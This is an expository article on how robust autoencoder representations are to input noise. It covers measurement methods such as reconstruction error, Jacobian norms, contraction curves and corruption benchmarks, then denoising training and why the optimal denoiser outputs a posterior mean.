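# Noise robustness of autoencoder representations and the role of latent regularisation in denoising

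## What does it mean for a learned representation to be robust to noise?

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. People use autoencoders to shrink data, clean up images and signals, flag unusual cases, and give other programs a compact description of a picture or recording. The inputs are rarely clean. A camera adds grain in poor light, and a faulty sensor drops readings. Robustness to noise is how well the autoencoder still works on such inputs, and it depends a good deal on which part of the autoencoder's work one measures.

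An autoencoder consists of an encoder $f$, which turns an input $x$ into a latent code $z = f(x)$, and a decoder $g$, which turns the code back into a reconstruction $r(x) = g(f(x))$. The code is "latent" because it is internal to the network, and researchers also call it a representation. In the simple version described in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010), the encoder is $f(x) = s(Wx + b)$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a vector, and $s$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps each value to between 0 and 1. The decoder has much the same form with its own weights, and deeper networks stack several such layers.

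Training adjusts the weights, a small step at a time, to reduce the reconstruction loss. For inputs such as grey-scale pixels this is usually the squared error

$$L(x, r(x)) = \sum_j (x_j - r(x)_j)^2,$$

averaged over the training examples. The network needs no labels, because the input doubles as the right answer.

The standard example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each. MIT's *Representation Learning* course notes show an autoencoder that compresses each image into a code of two numbers. Images of the same digit get similar codes, although the network was trained without digit labels. This makes the codes useful for other jobs, called downstream tasks. For example, one can discard the decoder, freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on the codes. *PCAE* (2026) reports a 1.44% error rate on MNIST for such a classifier,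 compared with 1.57% to 3.76% when the codes come from four competing autoencoders.

### The copying problem

The reconstruction loss does not account for noise, and a network can drive it to zero without learning anything. If the code has as many numbers as the input, the encoder can pass every pixel through unchanged and the decoder can do the same. Vincent and colleagues point out that any invertible $W$ works equally well in a linear network, as long as the decoder applies its inverse. A network with a sigmoid can come close to copying too, since small enough weights keep the sigmoid in the nearly straight middle part of its curve. *Identity Crisis* (2019) constructs a copying solution for deeper linear networks in which no layer is narrower than the input, but cautions that this only proves copying is possible. The networks that learned to copy in its experiments showed no sign of using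 this construction.

A network that copies its input exactly can get a perfect training score without removing any noise. Given a noisy image $x + \varepsilon$, it returns $x + \varepsilon$. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.3$ on each of 784 pixels, the squared error against the clean image averages $784 \times 0.09 \approx 71$ both before and after the image passes through the network.

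The traditional remedy is to make the code shorter than the input, so that the network must discard some information. Vincent and colleagues describe the hope that it will keep what is useful and discard noise, though its reconstruction will be imperfect. A short code does not guarantee this. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) note that even a code of one number can overfit if the encoder and decoder are powerful enough to give each training image its own index. Training would then not determine which number a noisy image gets.

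### The code, the reconstruction and the decision

Let $x$ be a clean image of a handwritten 7 and $\tilde{x}$ a grainy version shot in poor light. Let $f$ be the encoder, $g$ the decoder, and $h$ a downstream classifier that takes the code as input. The code is robust if $f(\tilde{x})$ stays close to $f(x)$. The reconstruction is robust if $g(f(\tilde{x}))$ stays close to the clean $x$. The decision is robust if $h(f(\tilde{x}))$ is still "7".

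A stable code, a clean reconstruction and a correct classification don't always occur together, as a few imagined cases show. The copying autoencoder's code is just the picture, so noise changes both by the same amount, and the reconstruction is as grainy as the photograph. The classifier may well answer "7" anyway, because grain scattered over 784 pixels rarely adds up to the shape of another digit. Now suppose the writer gave the 7 a very short bar, so that its clean code sits right beside the classifier's boundary between 7 and 1. Noise could then barely move the code and leave the reconstruction looking fine, but still change the answer to "1". An encoder that gives every picture the same code is completely stable but useless, because the code carries no information about the picture. This is presumably why Vincent and colleagues define a good representation as one that can be obtained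 robustly from a corrupted input and that helps to recover the clean one.

The test for the reconstruction compares the output with the clean image, because a network that copies its input would score perfectly against the noisy one. *Surrogate Modeling of 3D Rayleigh-Benard Convection with Equivariant Autoencoders* (2025), which compresses simulations of a fluid heated from below, adds noise to a snapshot of the fluid and measures the error against the original snapshot. It also trains a variant with an extra loss term that pulls the codes of the clean and noisy snapshots together, with the aim of improving the reconstruction.

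A representation that changes less under noise is not always more useful for classification. *Beyond Raw IQ* (2026) compares a 16-number code with raw samples for networks that identify the modulation scheme of a radio transmission. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the signal, the code had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to its low-noise version, against 0.30 for the raw samples. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) The code also gave better classification under heavy noise, but a network working on the raw samples did better under light noise. A likely reason is that 16 numbers cannot hold all the detail a classifier could use, which only matters once the noise no longer obscures that detail.

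### Kinds of noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Masking noise sets a random fraction $\nu$ of the pixels to 0. Salt-and-pepper noise also picks a random fraction, but sets each chosen pixel to black or white with equal probability. Vincent and colleagues used all three in 2010, and researchers still use them. For example, *SOSAE* (2025) tests its codes with masking and Gaussian noise. All three have rough real-world counterparts. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, link Gaussian noise to low light and the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise to bit errors. Masking imitates missing values.

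Gaussian, masking and salt-and-pepper noise pose quite different problems for the network. Gaussian noise disturbs every pixel but leaves some information in each. Masking erases the chosen pixels and leaves the others exact, so the network can fill the gaps only by using the dependence between pixels. Most of a digit image is black background, and a black pixel set to 0 is still black, so masking mainly damages the strokes. Salt-and-pepper noise also adds white dots to the background. There is no common scale on which a given $\sigma$ equals a given $\nu$.

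Noise can also be added to the code, which tests only the decoder because the encoder has already run. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) does this with FlatDINO, a network that compresses image features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision model. Below $\sigma = 0.2$ the decoded pictures looked the same as without noise. At higher levels their quality fell faster than with equivalent noise on the uncompressed features. A $\sigma$ of 0.2 on the code is not comparable with 0.2 on pixels, because the scale of the code is arbitrary. A network could multiply all its code numbers by ten and have the decoder divide by ten without changing any reconstruction, and the same code noise would then have a tenth of the effect.

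All of this noise is random, in the sense that nobody picks it with the network in mind. An adversary does, by searching for the small change that does the most damage to one particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich draw the line as average case against worst case. For a classifier $F$ that maps a picture to a label $y$, they compare

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[P(F(c(x)) = y)\big] \quad \text{with} \quad \min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(F(x + \delta) = y).$$

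The left expression is the accuracy averaged over corruptions $c$ as they occur in the world, and the right expression is the accuracy under the most harmful change $\delta$ of size less than $b$.

### How far the code moves

For small noise, the encoder's derivatives determine how far the code moves. The encoder Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of these derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which code number $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. With 784 pixels and a 32-number code, $J$ has 32 rows and 784 columns. Adding small noise $\varepsilon$ to the input moves the code by approximately $J\varepsilon$.

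Shrink the picture to two neighbouring pixels, and let the encoder blend them: $z_1 = 0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2$ and $z_2 = 0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2$. Then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If both pixels brighten by 0.1, both code numbers rise by 0.1. If one pixel brightens by 0.1 and the other darkens by 0.1, as grain might cause, the code numbers change by only 0.02 and −0.02. The two stretch factors, 1 and 0.2, are the singular values of $J$. Every matrix has singular values, each with its own input direction, and these directions are at right angles to each other. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the most the matrix can stretch any input.

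The Frobenius norm summarises the matrix as one number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here the sum is $0.36 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 1.04$, so the norm is about 1.02. The sum also equals $1^2 + 0.2^2$, because the squared Frobenius norm of any matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, as Lu (2026) explains in a textbook on generative models.

The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ measures the code's sensitivity to random noise, and the largest singular value of $J$ measures its sensitivity to an adversary. Under Gaussian noise the squared movement of the code averages $\sigma^2 \|J\|_F^2$. At $\sigma = 0.1$ this is 0.0104 for the blending encoder, compared with 0.02 for the pixels themselves. An adversary would put the whole disturbance into the direction with the largest singular value. The difference between random and adversarial disturbances is modest with two pixels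 but large with 784 pixels and a 32-number code, because random noise spreads over 784 directions and the code responds to at most 32 of them. To first order, an adversary with a disturbance of the same total length can make the squared movement at least $784/32 = 24.5$ times the random average, which is about five times the distance.

A small Frobenius norm does not by itself make a good encoder. An encoder that multiplies both pixels by 0.72 also has a squared Frobenius norm of about 1.04, so random noise moves its code as far as it moves the blending encoder's. But it shrinks picture and grain alike, and a decoder that multiplies by 1.39 restores both. The blending encoder shrinks selectively, but a decoder can still reverse this. If the decoder computes one pixel with weights 3 and −2 and the other with −2 and 3, it stretches the difference between the pixels fivefold and reproduces the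 photograph with all its grain, even though the code hardly moved.

In a network with sigmoids, $J$ changes from one input to the next, and the approximation holds only for small noise. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, used it to translate input noise into code noise for a one-layer encoder. When the noise is small, Gaussian noise on the pixels has nearly the same effect as Gaussian noise on the code with covariance $\sigma^2 JJ^\top$. In the two-pixel example, a round cloud of noise around the image becomes an ellipse around the code, five times as long as it is wide.

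### The data manifold

The blending encoder is useful if differences between neighbouring pixels are mostly grain, but harmful if they mark the edge of a stroke. Which directions an encoder should shrink therefore depends on the data. Most of the literature on this question assumes the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. For example, a 28 by 28 grid filled with random greys practically never looks like a digit. The grids that do look like digits are a tiny fraction of all possible grids, and they differ from one another in a few ways, such as slant, size and thickness of stroke. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) adds that the data need not lie exactly on the surface, only become rapidly rarer away from it, and that there may be several disconnected surfaces of different dimension.

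The manifold hypothesis explains why we can expect to remove noise. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so if the surface around a given 7 had, say, 12 dimensions, then on average only 12/784 of the noise's squared length, about 1.5%, would lie along it. The rest would push the image off the surface to where there are no digits, and a network that has learned the surface can push it back. The remaining 1.5% turns the 7 into a slightly different and equally plausible 7, so it can't be detected from the image. The Jacobian of a good encoder would therefore have sizeable singular values along the surface and tiny ones across it.

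Reconstruction loss alone does not favour that pattern, so researchers add something to training that might. Latent regularisation covers any such constraint on the code or on the map that produces it. The oldest form is a small code, which cannot hold everything about the input. A sparse autoencoder may have a long code, but a penalty keeps most of its numbers near zero for any one input. A contractive autoencoder adds the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder Jacobian to the loss. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and training pulls that distribution towards a fixed one. Adding noise to the code during training makes the decoder learn to handle codes that are slightly off. Denoising training leaves the code unconstrained and changes the task instead. The network receives a corrupted input and has to produce the clean one, so copying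 the input no longer minimises the loss.

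## How is robustness to noise measured?

Testing whether one of these constraints makes an autoencoder more robust requires different measures for the reconstruction, the code and the downstream decision. Some common measures can improve even when robustness does not.

### Error in the reconstruction

For the reconstruction, the usual measure is the mean squared error against the clean target. With $d$ pixels, a noisy input $\tilde{x}$ and a clean image $x$, it is

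$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j (r(\tilde{x})_j - x_j)^2,$$

averaged over test images and noise draws. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same error in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ gives the noisy image an error of $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, or 20 dB. An autoencoder that cuts the error to a quarter, 0.0025, reaches 26 dB. One that outputs a smooth-looking digit at 19 dB has done harm, because the noisy input was closer to the clean image than that.

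The PSNR of the noisy input depends on whether the program clips pixels back into the range from 0 to 1, as many do. Most MNIST pixels are black, and at a black pixel clipping removes the half of the noise draws that fall below 0. With $\sigma = 0.1$, this reduces the mean squared error there from 0.01 to 0.005, so a nearly black image starts at almost 23 dB instead of 20 dB. Two papers that both report $\sigma = 0.1$ may therefore start from inputs nearly 3 dB apart. The order of averaging also affects the reported PSNR. Two images with mean squared errors of 0.01 and 0.0001 have PSNRs of 20 and 40 dB, which average to 30 dB, but the PSNR of their average error is 23 dB.

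Measuring error against the noisy input would reward copying and penalise denoising. Suppose the output keeps a fraction $a$ of the noise, so that $r(\tilde{x}) = x + a\varepsilon$. Its error is $a^2\sigma^2$ against the clean image and $(1-a)^2\sigma^2$ against the noisy input. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a perfect denoiser ($a = 0$) has an error of 0.01 against the noisy input, even though its output matches the clean image exactly. This is why most experiments start from clean images and add the noise themselves.

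PSNR treats all pixels alike, so it can miss damage that a viewer would notice, and the choice of measure changes the size of a result. Zou, Huang and Jiang (2026), in *Noise-Regularized Training for Learned Image Compression*, trained an image compressor to reconstruct clean images from inputs with added Gaussian noise. The compressor is an autoencoder that rounds its code and stores it as a file. On one set of clean test photographs, it needed 1.63% less storage than one trained without added noise at equal PSNR, but 2.84% less at equal DISTS, a measure of perceived similarity.

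### Movement of the code

For small noise, the root-mean-square displacement of the code is $\sigma\|J\|_F$, where $J$ is the encoder Jacobian. Novak, Bahri and colleagues derive this rule for any network output in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018). Output $i$ moves by $\sum_j J_{ij}\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is the noise at pixel $j$. Squaring this sum gives products $\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k$, which average to 0 when $j \neq k$ because the noise at different pixels is independent. The remaining terms average $J_{ij}^2\sigma^2$, and summing them over $i$ and $j$ gives the mean squared displacement, $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$.

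The Jacobian norm depends on the input. Novak and colleagues measured an MNIST classifier's sensitivity along a loop through three training digits and found it much lower near the digits than between them. Averaging the norm over images of random grey pixels would therefore be a poor measure of an encoder's sensitivity on digits, so the average should use held-out real images.

The rule also stops holding once the noise is large enough for the Jacobian to change along the way. Over 784 pixels, noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, introduced the contraction ratio to cover such distances. They took an image $x_0$ from held-out data, drew a random point $x_1$ at distance $r$ from it, and compared the two distances:

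$$\frac{\|f(x_1) - f(x_0)\|}{\|x_1 - x_0\|}.$$

A ratio below 1 means that the encoder brings the two points closer together. Plotting the average ratio against $r$ gives a contraction curve. At very small $r$ the root-mean-square ratio is $\|J\|_F/\sqrt{d}$, which for the two-pixel blending encoder is $\sqrt{1.04/2} \approx 0.72$. At $r = 2.8$ the curve gives the average ratio for a digit under noise of $\sigma = 0.1$. The curve's shape matters as well as its height, because a ratio that is the same at every distance is only a global change of scale, as Rifai and colleagues point out. In their tests, most encoders contracted more strongly at larger distances, as their sigmoids flattened out, while the contractive autoencoder's ratio rose at first.

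A Lipschitz constant bounds the ratio for all pairs of inputs at once. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\| \leq K\|u - v\| \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } v.$$

For a smooth encoder, the smallest such $K$ is the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian over all inputs. *Stabilizing Multimodal Autoencoders* (2025) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Researchers therefore use bounds and estimates.

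Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the separate layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network, but the bound is often very loose. The two-pixel encoder has a constant of 1 and the decoder that inverts it has a constant of 5, so the product is 5. Together they reproduce the input exactly, so the true constant is 1. Errors in the constants of single layers also multiply. Luo and colleagues point out that an earlier paper used 1 for the sigmoid instead of the exact value, 1/4, which inflates the bound 64-fold over three sigmoid layers.

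Sampling avoids this, but it can miss the input where the gradient is largest. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) takes the largest gradient norm over a sample of inputs, which cannot exceed the true Lipschitz constant. *Stabilizing Multimodal Autoencoders* also samples, but it uses the Frobenius norm, which for a 32-number code can be up to $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times the spectral norm. Its estimate can therefore be above or below the true constant.

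Zou and colleagues estimated sensitivity without derivatives by perturbing each of 24 photographs in 64 random directions and recording the largest change in output per unit of change in input. They repeated this with four perturbation sizes, from 0.005 to 0.05, and trusted only reductions that appeared at all four. At a size of 0.01, training on noisy inputs lowered the estimate by 12.0% for the encoder and 8.4% for the encoder and decoder together. Because each photograph has more than a million pixel values, the largest change found in 64 random directions is still closer to a typical case than to the worst one.

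### The scale problem

The arbitrary scale of the code makes noise levels on codes hard to compare, and it also affects displacement, the contraction ratio and the Lipschitz constant. Dividing the code by 10 and multiplying the decoder's input by 10 leaves every reconstruction unchanged, but it shrinks each entry of the encoder Jacobian to a tenth, so $\|J\|_F^2$ falls a hundredfold. By this measure the encoder looks much more robust, but the codes of a 7 and a 1 are also ten times closer together. A linear classifier with weights ten times as large makes the same decision as before on every input, clean or noisy.

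Some designs prevent an autoencoder from lowering its measured sensitivity just by shrinking its code. Rifai and colleagues made the decoder reuse the encoder's weight matrix, transposed, so shrinking the encoder's weights also shrinks the decoder's. Zou and colleagues trained compressors that round each number in the code to a whole number, so dividing the code by 10 would destroy detail. If an autoencoder has a separate decoder and no rounding, its sensitivity figures mean little until the scale of the code is fixed.

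The simplest repair is to divide the displacement by the spread of the clean codes:

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - f(x')\|^2}},$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two different clean images. If $S = 0.05$, noise moves the code by about a twentieth of the distance between two typical images, and the factor of ten cancels.

Other measures are less reliable. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides by the length of the clean code, which cancels the scale but depends on where zero lies. Adding 100 to every code number and subtracting it again in the decoder would leave the reconstructions unchanged but make any displacement look tiny. *The Neuromorphic Supremacy* (2026) tracks how far the average code of each class moves, relative to a scaling factor. If noise pushes half of a class's codes one way and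 the other half equally far the opposite way, the average stays the same even though every code has moved.

Even $S$ can be distorted if the code numbers have very different scales. Suppose a code has two numbers, each with a spread of 1, and noise moves the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.5. The relative displacement is about 0.35. If the encoder multiplies the first number by 100 and the decoder undoes this, the first number dominates both distances and the relative displacement drops to about 0.01. Dividing each code number by its standard deviation before computing $S$ prevents this.

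In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) divide the distance an image's internal code moves by the median distance between clean points. They also use a measure that needs no units, the share of perturbed images whose own clean version is among their ten nearest clean neighbours. They applied both to 48 small MNIST classifiers, 45 of them trained on adversarially perturbed digits, and the results seemed to contradict the accuracy figures. Networks trained against an $\ell_\infty$ attack lost the least accuracy under their own attack. But their codes moved the most among the defended networks, by 0.233 of the median distance at the largest attack size, and only 30% of the perturbed images still had their clean version among the ten nearest neighbours.

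Much of that contradiction probably arises because the attacks were not equally strong. The $\ell_\infty$ attack in this study changes one pixel by the full allowance and the rest by less, while another attack, FGSM, changes every pixel by the full allowance. At the same nominal size, an undefended network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM and 5.5 under $\ell_\infty$. Under the strongest FGSM attack, the networks that lost more accuracy also had codes that moved further. The FGSM-trained network lost 32.6 points and its codes moved by 0.206, compared with 72.1 points and 0.300 for the $\ell_\infty$-trained network and 85.6 points and 0.414 for the undefended one. Ismalej and colleagues measured these distances on a three-dimensional map of the codes, and their networks were classifiers, so the exact values may not carry over to autoencoders.

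### Accuracy on a downstream task

For a downstream task, the natural measure is the accuracy of a trained classifier at several noise levels, such as $\sigma = 0$, 0.1 and 0.2. A single level is not enough because the ranking of two representations can change with the noise level. In *Beyond Raw IQ*, a 16-number radio code gave higher accuracy than raw samples under heavy noise but lower accuracy under light noise.

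The result also depends on whether the encoder is trained further before testing. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the codes of a frozen encoder, so it tests the codes that the original training produced. Fine-tuning uses labels to train the encoder further, together with the classifier, so any robustness measured afterwards may come from that extra training. *DINOv2* (2023) used linear probes for its robustness tests and cautioned that most published results come from fine-tuned networks. Rifai and colleagues measured contraction before fine-tuning and classification error after it, so the two figures describe different versions of the encoder.

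Papers that use a probe do not always say whether they trained it on clean or noisy codes. A probe trained on clean codes and tested on noisy ones shows whether noise moves the codes across the classifier's decision boundaries. A probe trained on noisy codes can learn to correct for a systematic shift, so it shows whether the codes still contain the relevant information. An encoder whose codes shift systematically under noise could therefore fail the first test and pass the second.

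Flip probability measures how often noise changes a classifier's prediction, so it requires no labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich define it for noise as the share of noisy copies of an image whose predicted class differs from the prediction for the clean image. A classifier that always predicts "7" has a flip probability of 0, so accuracy should be reported too.

### Corruption benchmarks

The standard corruption test for photographs is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severity levels, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Three of the 15 are types of pixel noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (which arises because light comes in discrete packets) and impulse noise. The others are blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression.

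The benchmark's summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older image classifier, so that hard corruptions do not dominate:

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mCE is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and ResNet-50, a deeper and more accurate network, scored 76.7%.

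A network can have a low mCE simply because it classifies clean images better. Suppose a network gets 10% of clean images and 40% of corrupted ones wrong, and the reference network gets 40% and 70% wrong. The corruption error is 40/70, or 57%, even though corruption raised both networks' error by 30 points. The relative mCE subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, so here it would be 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that mCE improved from AlexNet to ResNet but relative mCE got worse, suggesting that robustness itself had declined.

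ImageNet-C was still in regular use in 2025 and 2026. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a large vision model and compares it with others by training linear probes on frozen encoders. Two of the competitors, PEcore and SigLIP 2, had almost the same clean accuracy (89.3% and 89.1%) but ImageNet-C error scores of 22.7 and 30.0. DINOv3 had the lowest error score, 19.6, with a clean accuracy of 88.4%. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, also reports a gap between clean and corrupted performance. Two networks with clean accuracies above 97% made 1.55 and 1.85 times the corruption errors of the reference network.

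However, mCE figures from different papers are often not comparable. *uTHCD-C* uses a different reference network, VGG16-BN. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses 19 corruptions and a ResNet18, and *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, uses 49 corruptions. *ODF-Net* (2026) defines mCE as 100 minus the mean accuracy, without dividing by a reference, and warns in a footnote against comparing it with normalised mCE.

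The choice of reference can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A has errors of 20% and 60% on two corruptions, and model B has errors of 40% and 45%. With reference errors of 40% and 80%, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.78, so A ranks first. With reference errors of 80% and 50%, A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.70, so B ranks first.

Average accuracy across corruption types is a poor measure of robustness to noise. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, averaged 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, but scored 55.0% under brightness changes and only 13.0% under Gaussian noise.

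### How three latent spaces change with noise

Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2024), in *Latent Space Characterization of Autoencoder Variants*, studied the shape of the latent space instead of a displacement. They trained three autoencoders on MNIST: a convolutional one, which slides small filters across the image, a denoising one with the same layers, and a variational one. Only the denoising network trained on noisy images, with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.05$. Each code had 128 numbers at each of 49 positions, or 6,272 in all, eight times as many as the image has pixels. The test used 300 digits per noise level, from clean up to 0.1 in steps of 0.01. (The preprint gives these steps as standard deviations. The conference version calls them variances in one place, but its figure labels agree with the preprint.)

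For each image, Shrivastava and colleagues rearranged the code into three matrices, one each for height, width and channel, and computed a covariance matrix from each. The rank of a covariance matrix is the number of independent directions in which the values vary. Codes with the same three ranks lie on one smooth surface, and the surfaces for different ranks join into a whole that is not smooth.

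The ranks varied from image to image in the convolutional and denoising networks. On clean digits, the channel rank ranged from 29 to 48 in both. At a noise level of 0.1, it ranged from 34 to 48 in the convolutional network and from 47 to 48 in the denoising network. In the variational network, it was 48 for every image at every noise level. The researchers then used distances between the covariance matrices to place the images in a common space, and compared the subspaces that clean and noisy images occupied. As noise increased, the convolutional network's subspace lost dimensions and rotated away from the clean one. The denoising network's subspace changed in the same way but more slowly, while the variational network's subspace kept its dimensions and orientation. PSNR tended to fall in the convolutional and denoising networks and stayed level in the variational network.

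The constant rank is weak evidence of robustness. With 49 positions, the channel covariance cannot have a rank above 48, because subtracting the mean removes one dimension. The other two ranks cannot exceed 7. The variational network had the maximum on all three, but so would a code made of random numbers. Rank also counts a direction with almost no variance the same as one with a lot.

The steady PSNR and unchanged subspace are better evidence that noise barely affected the variational code. But the study's design makes it hard to attribute this to the variational penalty. The convolutional and denoising networks have a direct connection that carries the image into the code through a single filter layer, which gives noise a short path. The variational network had a standard architecture, apparently without this connection, and a different loss. Comparing the convolutional and denoising networks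 is fairer because they share layers and loss and differ only in training noise. In that comparison, training on noise slowed the change in the latent space but did not stop it. The study did not train a classifier on the codes, so it is unclear whether the variational network's stable codes separate the digits as well as the other networks' codes do.

### What a fair test reports

A fair test reports performance on both clean and noisy data. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) recommends looking first at the average increase in error over the clean case, because mean corruption error (mCE) is relative to a reference model. But the increase can mislead on its own. An autoencoder with an error of 0.006 on both clean and noisy images shows no increase, but it is worse on both than one whose error rises from 0.001 to 0.004.

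The evaluation also covers several noise levels, some above and some below the training level, and includes the error of the noisy input before denoising at each. For measures of the code, it includes an explanation of how the scale was fixed.

Finally, a good test includes kinds of noise that the network did not train on. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and expected anyone who did so to declare it. This has become hard to enforce because many models now train on images from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur and compression damage as ImageNet-C. A model trained on such data may score well because it has already trained on those corruptions. Li and colleagues therefore built six artificial distortions that rarely occur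 online, such as replacing each tile of a photograph with a different picture of similar colour. The accuracies of nine web-trained models on these distortions had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on older benchmarks. A denoising autoencoder has the same problem by design, because it is trained to remove a known corruption. If it trained on Gaussian noise, testing it on more Gaussian noise measures how well it learned that task, so salt-and-pepper or masking noise is needed to test whether it learned anything more general.

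## What does an autoencoder learn when it is trained to remove noise?

Denoising training changes only the input to an ordinary autoencoder. When the loss is squared error, the ideal network's output can be derived exactly.

### The training procedure

Each training step starts with a clean input $x$, such as a digit image. The program corrupts it at random into $\tilde{x}$, for example by adding Gaussian noise or setting some of the pixels to 0. The encoder turns the corrupted image into a code $f(\tilde{x})$, and the decoder turns the code into a reconstruction $r(\tilde{x}) = g(f(\tilde{x}))$. The program then compares the reconstruction with the clean image and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce

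$$\|r(\tilde{x}) - x\|^2.$$

The program draws new noise each time an image is used in training, so the network rarely gets the same corrupted copy twice. After training, the encoder receives inputs without added noise.

Copying the input would leave all the noise in the output, so training discourages this even if the code is longer than the input.

### Origins and early results

In 1987 Yann LeCun, in his doctoral thesis and in a paper with Patrick Gallinari and others, trained networks to restore binary patterns after flipping some of the bits. He wanted to know how many patterns a network could memorise. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, revived the procedure to learn codes that help with classification. They reasoned that the important structure in an image shows up in many pixels at once, so an encoder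 should be able to find it when some pixels are missing, and should give a partly destroyed image "almost the same representation" as the intact one.

At the time, deep networks were hard to train from random starting weights. A common remedy was to train one layer at a time without labels, feed its codes to the next layer, and finally fine-tune the whole stack with labels. Vincent and colleagues used a denoising autoencoder for each layer, with masking noise. In the longer study of 2010, Vincent and colleagues compared such stacks with stacks of ordinary autoencoders and with deep belief networks, a rival design that learned each layer as a probability model. All the networks in this comparison had three hidden layers. The test errors, in per cent, included these:

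| Task | Ordinary autoencoders | Deep belief network | Denoising autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, full training set | 1.40 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| MNIST, 10,000 training images | 3.46 | 3.11 | 2.84 |
| Rotated digits | 10.30 | 10.30 | 9.53 |
| Digits on random noise | 11.28 | 6.73 | 10.30 |
| Digits on photographs | 23.00 | 16.31 | 16.68 |
| Rotated digits on photographs | 51.93 | 47.39 | 43.76 |

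Denoising helped most on the harder images. On the full MNIST set, the difference from ordinary autoencoders was smaller than the margin of error. The deep belief network still performed best by a wide margin on digits with random backgrounds. Vincent and colleagues attribute this to a match between that kind of background and the assumptions about pixels built into the network.

The type of noise also affected the error. On the 10,000-image task, salt-and-pepper noise lowered the error to 2.66%, and to 2.48% when the loss gave extra weight to the corrupted pixels. With Gaussian noise, the error was 2.61% on that task but 11.73% on digits with random backgrounds, no better than with ordinary autoencoders.

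Two further experiments help explain the gains. In one, Vincent and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on noisy images without requiring them to recover the clean ones. This sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt, but always did worse than denoising. Since both kinds of network trained on noisy images, the benefit of denoising came from the clean target. In the other, they trained a linear classifier on the encoders' codes before any fine-tuning. Its error on MNIST fell from 5.33% on raw pixels to 1.20% on the third layer's codes. When the same network had random weights, the error rose from layer to layer, so the improvement came from what the layers had learned.

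### The best denoiser is an average

Many different clean images could have produced a given noisy image $\tilde{x}$. Let $m$ be their average, with each one weighted by how probable it is given $\tilde{x}$. If the network outputs $r$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x - r\|^2 \mid \tilde{x}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\|x - m\|^2 \mid \tilde{x}\big] + \|m - r\|^2.$$

This follows from writing $x - r$ as $(x - m) + (m - r)$ and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because $x - m$ averages to zero. The network cannot change the first term on the right, which measures how much the possible clean inputs differ from one another. The second term is zero only if $r = m$, so the best possible denoiser outputs the average of the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one.

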